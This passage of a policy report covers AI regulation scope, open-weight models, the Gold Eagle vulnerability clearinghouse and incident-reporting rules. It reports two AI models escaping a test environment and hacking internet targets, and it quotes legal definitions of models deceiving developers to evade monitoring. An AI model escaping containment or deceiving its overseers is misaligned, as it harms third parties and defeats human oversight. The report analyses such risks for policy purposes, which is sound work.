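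Because the definition depends on the market, lawyers have to follow the model along the supply chain. The law firm Freshfields describes a developer that supplies its model to a company outside the EU, which builds it into a product and sells it inside the EU. The developer is generally the model's provider, but if it clearly excluded the EU from the permitted uses, the company that built the product becomes the provider instead. A small Brazilian software firm that overlooked such a clause could take on a provider's duties for a model it did not train and whose documentation it has never seen.

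Mondaq points out that the Act also left open when a company that fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of a new one. The Commission answered this with the one-third compute rule. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that a company that exceeds that threshold generally has obligations only for its modification.

### Start-ups and subsidiaries

The revenue test works worst for a start-up with a very large model and little revenue. A training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, or about $70 million now if computing has kept getting cheaper at the same rate. A start-up with $50 million in revenue could pay either amount only with investors' money, which the test ignores. Such a company could have a billion dollars in the bank and still have only the lower tier's duties.

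California's legislators reasonably wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but a small company can be at the frontier. New York's original law instead defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The start-up would have met that test at 2024 prices but probably not at current ones, unless it had trained other frontier models too.

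Counting either revenue or spending would be better than counting only one. California could make this change through its yearly review, because the statute requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates that keep the upper tier focused on "well-resourced frontier developers".

If a conglomerate controls a start-up, the conglomerate's revenue counts and the start-up moves to the upper tier. A minority investor's revenue does not count if the investor lacks control, however much the investor has put in. Neither act defines control, so lawyers could dispute whether an investor with 40 percent of the shares and several board seats has it.

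The acts combine affiliates' revenue but have no matching provision for their compute. Suppose two sister companies each use 6 × 10^25 FLOP on the same model. The model's total exceeds 10^26 FLOP, but on a literal reading neither company has used that much. New York probably closes this gap by defining "person" to include joint ventures and groups "acting in concert". California's act does not define "person", so a court there would have to decide whether the two companies count as one person.

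### Universities

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power for research. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that California has no such exemption. The EU AI Act excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research.

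New York's exemption covers universities "in New York State", so a Massachusetts university whose model runs on a server in Albany would not qualify. A New York university that turned its research model into a commercial service would lose the exemption for that activity. Neither limit is a pressing problem, since few universities can afford a run of 10^26 FLOP, but a university could reach that scale with donated computing time.

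### Models used only inside the company

A model can do damage before its developer sells it. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a closed testing environment and hacked targets on the internet over five days. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions, The Daily Signal reported. A law that applies only from the product launch would not cover a model at that stage.

California and New York define frontier developers by whether they train a frontier model, so a developer that never releases its model is still covered. It doesn't have to publish a release report, because both acts define "deploy" as making the model available to a third party and exclude access mainly for development or evaluation. It must still report critical safety incidents. If it is large, its published framework must also address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's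 oversight.

The EU's market-based definition is weaker for models used only inside a company. The Act's explanatory text excludes a model used purely for internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and people's rights are unaffected. A laboratory that used an unreleased model only to speed up its own research could argue that this exclusion applies. The US order lets a developer ask about a model still under development, but the review period is counted back from a planned release, so a company that plans no release has no date to count from.

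### Foreign developers

The EU AI Act imposes the same main duties on providers wherever they are located. A company outside the EU must generally also appoint a representative there whom the AI Office can contact. New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, while California's has no territorial limit. The difference may be small in practice, because any popular model that is free to download will soon be running in New York.

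Rules that cover a company can still be hard to enforce against it. Only the state attorney general can sue for the main civil penalties, and a judgment is hard to collect from a company with no American assets. The European Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the EU market, which is a serious threat to a company that sells access through its own servers but matters much less to one that has already released its model's weights.

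Foreign developers appear to fall outside the US framework. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, for The Wall Street Journal, that only makers of closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking capabilities would submit them for government review. His sources expected this to include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX. The order does not set this limit, so officials could widen the framework without a new order.

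### Open-weight models

The EU gives open models a limited exemption. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source license, publishes its weights and makes no money from it can skip the technical documentation and the information for companies that build on the model. If the provider is foreign, it also doesn't have to appoint a representative. All exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption ends if the model has systemic risk, as Freshfields notes, so providers of the most capable open models have the same duties as providers of closed ones.

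By contrast, the US framework reportedly left out American open-weight models in August 2026, however capable they were. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same plan as Ramkumar. The Daily Signal's sources said officials were considering including these models later. On August 13, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to cover open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. No public confirmation seems to have followed, and because the text is still secret, outsiders can't tell which version applies.

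California and New York make no exception for open weights. They define "deploy" to include making a model available for "modification" or "copying", which closely describes publishing the weights. But developers of open models have difficulty reporting incidents because they may never learn what a stranger did with a downloaded copy. In December 2025, New York's governor and legislators agreed that a developer could describe the limits of its knowledge when an unaffiliated company had modified the model, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The March amendments omitted that provision, but they let a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

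The main argument for covering open models is that nobody can recall them after release, so the weeks before release are the only chance to warn defenders. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing a model's degree of openness on a rigorous risk assessment. It finds that safety practices differ greatly among developers, who have no common standard for deciding when to release a model openly. Exempting open models also gives developers an incentive to choose a release they can't undo, because doing so lets them avoid the review.

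Opponents worry about where such rules could lead. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* criticizes repeated proposals in Congress to allow open release only of low-risk frontier models. It says these proposals would make it a crime to upload, or even download, some models. Banks and retailers also have good reasons to want open models, which they can run privately while keeping their data in-house. Reviewing American open models does nothing about Chinese ones, which an attacker can download just as easily.

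These objections apply much more strongly to a licensing law than to the US framework, under which review is voluntary and lasts at most 30 days. Exempting open models from such a review is hard to defend on security grounds. The Chinese models reduce the benefit of reviewing American ones, but defenders would still get up to a month's warning whenever an American open model was the first to reach a new level of skill.

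### The rules applied to four invented companies

The entries in the table apply if all four companies offer their models or products in California, New York and the EU, and if New York's law has taken effect. The laboratory and the start-up sell closed models. The fine-tuning firm used 10^22 FLOP to adapt a model that took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The foreign developer used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and has $800 million in revenue.

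| Company | California and New York | EU | US order and reported framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory: several models above 10^26 FLOP, $10 billion in revenue | Large frontier developer; all duties | Provider of models presumed to have systemic risk | Officials would probably expect it to submit its best models; voluntary |
| Start-up: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $50 million in revenue, no controlling parent | Frontier developer; basic duties, no civil penalty for breaking the transparency and reporting rules | The same duties as the laboratory, unless it rebuts the presumption | Depends on the model's hacking skills; voluntary |
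| Firm fine-tuning an open-weight model | Not covered | Not the model's provider, since it used far less than a third of the original compute; other parts of the Act may apply to its product | Very unlikely, unless its version proves exceptionally good at hacking |
| Foreign developer of an open-weight model | Large frontier developer on paper; hard to enforce | Provider of a model presumed to have systemic risk; no open-source exemption | Apparently outside, as both foreign and open |

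The start-up's duties vary most from place to place. In the EU it has the same ones as a company with 200 times its revenue, while in California it publishes little more than a product description.

If the foreign developer trained its model with only 5 × 10^25 FLOP, neither state law would cover it, but it would keep its EU duties. At 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the EU would normally treat the model as an ordinary general-purpose one, and the open-source exemption would apply if the license qualified.

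The fine-tuning firm is the most worrying case, because none of these frameworks would clearly require anyone to assess its version before release, even if the firm had removed the model's safeguards. The original developer might not know the version existed.

### Who receives early access and help

Frameworks also have to specify which organizations benefit. Executive Order 14409 treats trusted partners separately from the wider group of public authorities and critical infrastructure operators that are supposed to get easier access to security tools.

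The White House says early access for trusted partners is meant to "promote secure innovation" and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The first purpose could justify giving access to almost any company. The order sets no criteria for choosing partners and no application process, and because it creates no enforceable rights, a hospital that officials rejected could not sue under it. The law firm Pillsbury advises developers to examine how they select early-access partners and what contractual safeguards apply, so much of the practical work is left to developers.

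The administration reportedly cleared a broad launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 by July 8, 2026, which gave the first partners a head start of about two weeks. A large bank with its own security team can scan a lot of code in that time, but a rural hospital would probably still be reviewing the contract.

The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, warns that officials could secretly favor political allies, for example by giving one party's national committee early access before an election and refusing the other's. This example is hypothetical, and the Center has no evidence that it has happened. Publishing the partners' names after the early-access period would be an easy way to address this concern.

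The order offers small operators such as rural hospitals less than its promise of help suggests. It tells CISA to issue binding directives and other guidance, but the directives bind only federal agencies, so a local utility gets just the guidance. Small operators get access to covered models only "where appropriate". The order also tells officials to look for grant money, but for applicants developing AI tools to find vulnerabilities, so a water company that needs someone to install patches is unlikely to qualify.

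The order does not mention the volunteers who maintain free software, although hospitals and banks depend on their fixes. Smaller developers have trouble even learning what the rules are. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left open-source developers out when they previewed the framework, while the big companies have read it.

It would make more sense to choose early-access partners by how many organizations depend on them than to give every small bank a frontier model, because most small banks have nobody to run it. If the maker of a payments program used by 300 banks gets early access, it can find and fix a flaw for all 300. The banks then need the patch and a clear warning to install it.

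The state laws do less for operators. California can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature and other government bodies, and New York can send them to other government entities, but neither law requires anyone to warn operators such as hospitals. In the EU, companies that build on a model have a right to documentation from its provider, but the open-source exemption removes that right for many of the free models that small firms are most likely to use.

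## Setting up voluntary channels for security information

A rural hospital needs to know about the flaws that frontier models find in its software, even if it never runs such a model itself. The main US federal body for sharing these findings is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the Trump administration launched on July 14, 2026. Participation is voluntary, as in most such channels, so the organizers have to give companies reasons to take part.

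### The choices in any channel

People with dangerous information to share need to trust whoever runs the channel. A government agency can reach thousands of operators and knows what foreign hackers are looking for, but companies may fear that a regulator will hear about their mistakes. An industry group avoids that problem but has less reach, and it may favor its biggest members. In the United States, people place much of this trust in the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has spent decades putting people who find flaws in touch with the companies that can fix them.

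The organizer also has to decide who may join. An open channel receives more reports, including more useless ones. The Center's platform, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), accepts reports from anyone, even under a false name, although CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* warns that anonymity limits how much a reporter can join discussion of the case. Two private programs for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, have large corporate partners. Anthropic and Microsoft support Akrites, which the Linux Foundation created, and the security company Chainguard launched Athena with Cisco, Cloudflare, JPMorgan Chase and others, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

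Most channels request more than a claim that something is wrong. A finder who uses the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* gives the product and version, a technical description, the conditions an attacker would need, what the attacker would gain, and the tools the finder used. The Center also asks for a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the flaw is real, if possible. Someone then has to check the report, and a mistake at this stage can waste a volunteer's evening on a false report or leave a real flaw open.

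Deciding whom to tell after the software's maintainers is difficult. A flaw in a widely used component affects every product that contains it, and the makers of those products also need time to prepare, but each extra recipient could leak the information. If every organization has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking, telling ten of them creates about a 10 percent chance that the flaw gets out early, and telling a hundred creates a 63 percent chance. Security agencies manage this risk with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of color labels that set how far recipients may share information. The labels range from red, which restricts it to the people who received it, to "clear", which lets anyone share it. CISA, the NSA and agencies from Britain, Japan and the Netherlands put the "clear" label on their July guide, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With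 Security Researchers* (2026).

The deadline for publishing a flaw is the hardest choice at the moment. The CERT Coordination Center has traditionally published a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists, and Google's Project Zero team normally allows 90 days. A deadline keeps vendors from ignoring a report indefinitely. AI has strengthened the case for short deadlines, because attackers can now write an exploit for a newly discovered flaw within minutes. But AI has also flooded the people who write the fixes with reports, and a volunteer with 200 reports waiting can't meet a deadline that was manageable with five. A channel could reasonably set different deadlines for a large software company and for two people working in their spare time.

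### Who does what in Gold Eagle

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form the clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its four jobs were to coordinate scanning so that teams didn't all search the same code, to find and validate flaws, to coordinate and rank repairs, and to help distribute patches. The clearinghouse launched publicly 12 days after the deadline.

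| Body | What it does | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Leads and houses the clearinghouse | Who manages the daily work, and with what technical staff |
| CISA | Helps run it; handles the disclosure cases that come out of it | How it fits with CISA's older programs |
| Department of War, including the NSA | Advised on setting it up; supports it | What it contributes, and what the NSA may do with reported flaws |
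| Software Engineering Institute | Built its intake around VINCE | Its share of the work now that CISA has planned a new platform |

SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that, at the launch, the administration had not specified which agency would oversee daily operations, how it would protect sensitive data, or how Gold Eagle would work with existing CISA programs. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* placed it in the Treasury, with the other departments in support. By September, the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) described it as jointly managed by the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War. These accounts differ on who runs Gold Eagle, which matters to a company with an urgent problem.

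The NSA's role has not been explained clearly enough. The agency defends American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, and unpatched flaws help it do that. The order does not forbid the NSA from exploiting flaws reported to the clearinghouse. The agency may not intend to, but a researcher in Germany who has found a flaw in widely used software would want a written promise that it won't.

Section 2(d) omits NIST, which is odd because the agency runs the National Vulnerability Database, one of the main public catalogs of known flaws. The White House did include NIST in the part of the order about testing models.

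### One flaw's path through the clearinghouse

Suppose a bank's security team uses an AI model to examine a free software library that reads scanned checks. The model finds that a malformed image can make the library write data past the end of its allotted memory, which would let an attacker run programs on the bank's server. Two volunteers maintain the library, which is also part of a payments program that 300 banks use and a records system in several hospitals.

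The team's first problem is where to send the report. At the launch, officials said anyone could report to Gold Eagle through VINCE. A month later, CISA described Gold Eagle as an additional reporting channel for "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting" and told people to keep using VINCE for "traditional" disclosure. Our bank's flaw seems to belong in the AI-enabled group, but many researchers now use AI for part of a search and finish it by hand, and the guidance leaves unclear which channel they should use. The category's name can also confuse people. APTA Passenger Transport's *Critical Cybersecurity Updates for Transportation Stakeholders* (2026) told transit agencies they could report "AI-related vulnerabilities", which a reader could easily take to mean flaws in AI systems rather than flaws found with AI.

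Next, someone has to confirm that the flaw is real. A tester would run the malformed image against the right version of the library on an isolated machine and see whether the library crashes as the report claims. The Software Engineering Institute planned to use automation and AI to analyze and rank reports before its analysts saw them. According to the Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026), in CISA's ordinary cases, analysts ask the vendor to confirm a previously unknown flaw, and a laboratory assesses its technical impact if necessary. The two volunteers would prefer Gold Eagle to do this work before contacting them.

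Removing duplicate reports matters more with AI because teams that run similar models over the same popular code will find many of the same flaws. If a program has 100 flaws and five teams each find 60 of them independently, the maintainers receive 300 reports covering 99 flaws, so two-thirds of the reports are duplicates. Analysts check each new report against old cases and against the CVE list, which gives each publicly known flaw a number. This is hard because one mistake in the code can cause several different crashes, and two different mistakes can cause the same crash. If Gold Eagle wrongly merges our bank's report with an older one, the volunteers will fix the older flaw and leave the new one open.

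According to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026), a report that passes these checks and qualifies for coordinated disclosure opens a case in VINCE. An analyst puts the bank's team in touch with the two volunteers there and helps them correspond. The analyst should also bring in the maker of the payments program, which the bank's team may never have heard of.

CISA has been replacing this platform. It scheduled the launch of the successor, VINCE-NT, for September 17, 2026, and required all vulnerability reports to CISA to go through the new system after November 17. People can still use the old VINCE to contact the CERT Coordination Center, but those who file reports there after that date shouldn't expect CISA to act. Gold Eagle was two months old when the change was due to begin, so some reporters have had to learn two sets of instructions in their first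 half year.

Ranking decides how soon anyone works on the case. The administration does not appear to have published Gold Eagle's method, but CISA already ranks publicly known flaws by the criteria in *Unlocking Vulnrichment*. CISA considers whether attackers are using the flaw or have a public exploit, how much control the flaw would give them, and whether they can exploit it at will or must set something up each time. Our flaw has no public exploit, because nobody else knows about it. But it would give an attacker full control, and the attacker could email the same image to every bank that accepts scanned checks. With 300 banks exposed, it should rank near the top. The analyst can only find out how many banks are exposed by tracing which products contain the library, and many vendors don't publish a list of their components.

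Then the volunteers have to write the patch, which Gold Eagle can't order them to do. Experts who take part in the clearinghouse could help, and Gold Eagle could publicize fixes that users have made for old versions the volunteers no longer support. The maker of the payments program must then build the corrected library into its product, test it and release the update. If the volunteers publish their fix a month before the payments company is ready, attackers can compare the old and new code, work out the flaw and use it to steal from banks in the meantime.

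Finally, operators have to hear about the flaw and act. A good notice names the affected products, links to the patch, and offers a temporary defense, such as blocking that image format, for operators like a hospital that can't update its records system this week. Warnings can reach operators through agencies they already deal with. For example, the Federal Transit Administration urged transit agencies in September to read CISA's Gold Eagle announcement. It was only telling them that the clearinghouse existed, and a small transit agency would still need someone who could act on a warning about a particular flaw.

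### Why ranking and repair are the bottleneck

Software makers and researchers recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, about 310 a day and over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that the share of vulnerabilities attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

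So attackers exploited roughly 1,400 of the 100,000. Since the share held steady while the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws must have roughly doubled as well. A defender who somehow knew the 1,400 in advance could ignore the rest. In practice nobody does, and even a good ranking leaves a lot of work. Suppose a method catches 90 percent of the flaws that attackers will exploit and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others:

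0.90 × 1,400 + 0.05 × 98,600 = 1,260 + 4,930 = 6,190 flaws marked urgent

Defenders could postpone about 94,000 patches, which would save them a great deal of work. But four out of five flaws marked urgent would never be exploited, and 140 dangerous flaws would be among those left for later. The 1.4 percent exploitation rate may also rise. Writing exploits used to take skilled labor, so attackers were selective about which flaws they targeted, and a model that writes exploits in minutes gives them less reason to be selective.

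The repair figures are worse, with a recorded fix for only about 4 percent of the AI-found flaws that Anthropic has reported to maintainers. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that had been reported, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). This probably understates the repairs, because some reports were recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws that nobody has marked yet. Even if five times as many had been fixed, almost four out of five would still be open.

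Large companies can handle this volume if they assign enough people and machines to it. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security. Two volunteers with day jobs can't do anything similar, and a clearinghouse that only passed along more findings would make their situation worse. Gold Eagle's value therefore depends mostly on how many reports it keeps from reaching them and how much it helps them with the rest.

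### The criticism of August 2026

A month after the clearinghouse launched, several security experts told Cybersecurity Dive they doubted it would achieve much. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding security firm Corridor, thought the government did not need to step in because private companies were already doing the job well. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, could not see why the government had built a separate clearinghouse instead of giving more resources to existing ones.

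Others doubted particular functions. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, pointed out that officials can coordinate scanning only among those who have joined, while other researchers will keep scanning whatever they like. She thought stopping federal agencies from duplicating one another's scans was a more realistic aim. Dan Lorenc, the head of Chainguard, thought the worry about false reports was somewhat out of date because organizations had become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. He expected most people to keep reporting flaws directly to the software's maintainers and to use Gold Eagle only when a flaw needed national coordination.

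Some of these critics have a commercial interest. Lorenc's company launched a rival program, and Stamos works for a company that sells security for AI-written code. But Lorenc wanted the programs to work together, and he thought telling people about a flaw and what to do about it was a very important job for the government. Moussouris also saw value in a clearinghouse that checked reports, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected, if officials ran it well.

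The complaint about money is the most convincing. Moussouris said that the CERT Coordination Center did not have enough analysts for a program of this size and that reports could wait for weeks or months. If 200 reports came in each week and analysts could clear 150, the backlog after six months would be 1,300 reports, or nearly nine weeks of work. The White House (2026) said in its launch statement that Gold Eagle used the government's "existing authorities and resources", which does not suggest a large new budget.

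Collecting so many unpatched flaws in one place is also dangerous. Moussouris asked why a hacker would break into more than a thousand separate projects when one database holds all the bugs. CISA's own record supports this worry, since its access keys for Amazon's cloud service sat in a public code repository for six months, according to a post by Luta Security. A clearinghouse could limit the damage from a breach by deleting the technical details once the maintainer has them and keeping working exploits elsewhere. The administration does not seem to have explained which precautions it takes.

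The critics also disliked the choice of the Treasury. Large banks were among the first companies to use Claude Mythos Preview, which partly explains the choice, but the Treasury has no history of coordinating vulnerabilities and few relationships with the people who find them. Stamos noted that Congress had given this job to CISA, before Trump cut the agency's staff, ended an important forum for working with industry and froze many of its partnerships. Stamos wanted to rebuild CISA instead. That seems the better long-term plan, though it would have taken much longer than the 30 days the order allowed.

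### The government's answer and the results so far

A CISA fact sheet published on August 14 had already answered the objection that the government was trying to replace Akrites and Athena, though it did nothing to ease the shortage of analysts. It described Gold Eagle as a software tool that takes in, validates and removes duplicates from AI-enabled reports, and as a supplement to private efforts. This was much more modest than the launch statement, in which the White House promised to receive and patch flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before".

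At the Black Hat security conference that month, Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization". CISA also advised organizations to automate their ranking of flaws wherever possible, and in a binding directive it encouraged federal civilian agencies to prioritize fixes by demonstrable risk. This advice is sensible given the arithmetic above, but a community bank without a security team has no ranking process to automate.

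Participation is uncertain too. At the launch, the administration did not name the companies taking part, although Anthropic has said it would participate. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that getting industry to contribute could be one of the biggest challenges. Companies wanted to know what legal protection they would have, and the 2015 Sharing Act, on which Gold Eagle relied, was due to expire on September 30.

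CISA has also been losing experienced people. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee its work on tracking software flaws, was leaving after nearly six years (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*). Her departure came between the planned launch of VINCE-NT and the date CISA required everyone to use it. If CISA now manages its own cases in the new system, the bottleneck may have moved from the Center's analysts to CISA's.

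Moussouris had asked officials to record a baseline at the start so that people could later judge whether the clearinghouse helped. The administration does not appear to have published one, or any count of the flaws that Gold Eagle has validated, passed on or helped to fix. Outsiders could learn most of what they need from three numbers, none of which would reveal any flaw: the median time from report to validation, the median time from validation to patch, and the share of affected operators that installed the patch within a month.

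Some states are already acting. On August 10, 2026, for example, California's governor announced an AI Cyber Defense Program to help state systems and critical infrastructure find flaws and respond to incidents. State officials may know which local water companies have no one to install a patch, and could send someone to do it.

### Channels for attacks on AI models

Section 2(d) covers flaws in software, so a company that discovers a jailbreak or catches someone stealing model weights needs somewhere else to report it. These incidents usually can't be fixed by distributing a patch, so the developer may have to retrain the model, block accounts or change how it filters requests. Other developers want to know what the attack looked like so they can search their own records for similar ones.

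CISA's first serious attempt at such a channel was its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. CISA wrote it with AI companies and other partners after two exercises in which they rehearsed an incident involving an AI system. The playbook has checklists of what a company should send if it chooses to report an attack or a weakness, and it describes what CISA will do with the information. For example, if a bank reports that someone has poisoned the data behind its fraud-detection model, CISA can analyze the incident, compare it with other reports, and warn other organizations without naming the bank.

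A playbook like this is useful mainly because people settle the awkward questions before an emergency. But it needs CISA staff who answer the phone and know whom to call, and cuts to the agency's staff and partnerships came soon after the playbook appeared.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security. Sectors such as banking and electricity have long had ISACs, through which members warn one another about attacks. The new center would share information about AI threats across sectors, which makes sense because a hospital and a power company may use the same model and face the same attack. Seventeen months later, the administration does not appear to have opened the center, and Executive Order 14409 does not mention it. A power company that notices strange behavior in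 its AI system can tell its own sector's ISAC, the model's developer or CISA, but hospitals then depend on one of them to pass the warning on.

The developers have gone further among themselves. Under the Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 agreement, members share information about threats, worrying capabilities, and weaknesses such as jailbreaks. Rivals can keep up this exchange if each expects to benefit in turn. OpenAI loses little by telling Google about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models, and it may later need similar help from Google. A small group of specialists can also speak more frankly than a large one that includes officials.

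The drawback is that many organizations that need the information are not members. The Forum's six members do not include xAI, any Chinese developer, companies that fine-tune open-weight models, or the hospitals and banks that use AI models. Outsiders also have little evidence of how much information the members share with one another. An AI-ISAC could fill some of these gaps without replacing the Forum, if the Forum agreed to send it warnings with the sensitive details removed.

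### A government warning about distillation

Information also has to flow from the government to developers. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued an advisory accusing China-based companies of running "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American AI developers. It named six companies (Edwards, *NSA, FBI & CISA Issue Advisory on China-Based AI Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). They included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web.

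A company that distills a rival's model has to send it huge numbers of questions. If the company spreads those questions over thousands of accounts, each account can look like an ordinary customer's. A developer sees only what happens on its own service. Intelligence agencies may be able to connect accounts at several developers to the same company, so a joint warning can include information that no developer could have found alone.

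Publishing the advisory let the agencies reach small developers and cloud companies that have no contact with the NSA. It also alerted the accused companies that they were being watched, so they can now change their methods. The most useful details, such as the signs that reveal a group of linked accounts, are therefore better sent to developers privately.

The advisory was also partly about a trade dispute. Reuters reported in November that distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. It also reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. People disagreed about how much it had helped Chinese developers catch up. None of this makes the warning wrong, but if agencies use the same format for an attack on a hospital's software and a commercial grievance, operators will find it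 harder to tell which warnings they must act on that day.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Information sharing faced a major test when AI companies told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret and proves that a software update is genuine. The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced the disclosures on December 2, 2026, and said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026).

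Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Unreleased models made the discoveries, Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. The companies had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when", and they will not publish their methods.

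Gold Eagle's procedure would not suit a discovery like this. A check-reading library has two maintainers, who can fix a flaw with one patch, but a weakness in a widely used form of encryption affects an enormous number of products. The remedy is to move them all to post-quantum cryptography, which takes years. Post-quantum cryptography uses a different kind of mathematics, designed to withstand the quantum computers that may one day break today's methods, and the companies said that the weaknesses they had found do not affect it. Going to the government first was sensible, because only the government could push so many organizations to start switching without revealing the weakness to attackers.

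Public communication went badly. On November 30, Anthropic had published a different result, a theoretical attack on the lattice mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. It had shown the work to outside cryptographers and the government beforehand, and independent experts judged the attack impractical. So within one week, people were urged to adopt the new encryption quickly because AI had found a weakness in the old, and heard that AI had found one in the new encryption too. The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to remove several cryptographic methods, some of them common on websites and in cryptocurrencies. It did not say that anyone had broken these methods, and none is currently approved for such networks anyway. Bitcoin plunged, and even security experts struggled to judge the danger, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and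 Kay, 2026), which takes its title from a US official's attempt to calm people down.

The agencies could have avoided much of this without revealing anything useful to an attacker. They could have agreed on one statement with the companies in advance, explaining that there were two separate findings, which broad families of encryption each concerned, and what an ordinary bank should do in the next month. The companies and the government did coordinate their statements on December 5, but the panic had already started.

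Keeping the methods secret gives organizations more time to prepare, but perhaps not much. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third could too, and it may not tell anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). Under an order that Trump signed in June 2026, federal agencies have until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange encryption keys, until 2031 to change their digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish the rest. A hospital deciding which timetable to follow can't see the evidence that persuaded the two companies to choose the earlier one.

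## Requiring developers to report incidents and risks

OpenAI and Anthropic reported their cryptography findings to the government without any apparent legal duty to do so. Another company might have kept similar findings to itself, and the people who run a voluntary channel could not have required it to report them. Compulsory reporting is meant to cover events that companies would rather not disclose.

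*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) gives the usual reason for requiring developers to report. AI companies know much more than governments about how their models behave and fail, and they won't always volunteer bad news. Under a voluntary system, a company that discloses problems gets more scrutiny than one that stays silent. Requiring every developer to report reduces this disadvantage and gives officials reports in one format that they can count and compare.

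Drafters then have to decide what counts as an incident, when the reporting deadline starts to run, who receives the report and what the recipient does with it. A duty to report every odd event within a day would overwhelm an agency with reports of half-understood events while engineers were still trying to contain the problem. If the duty covers only proven disasters, the agency will mostly receive reports of events already in the news. A law can reasonably require short initial reports on many events or detailed reports on a few grave ones. California and New York require little detail about very few events, which is hard to justify.

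### What the three regimes require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
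- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

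New York copied these definitions but not California's 15-day deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed 15 days, but Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislative leaders got this reduced to 72 hours. The leaders also secured a requirement that companies report an incident when they reasonably believe it has happened.

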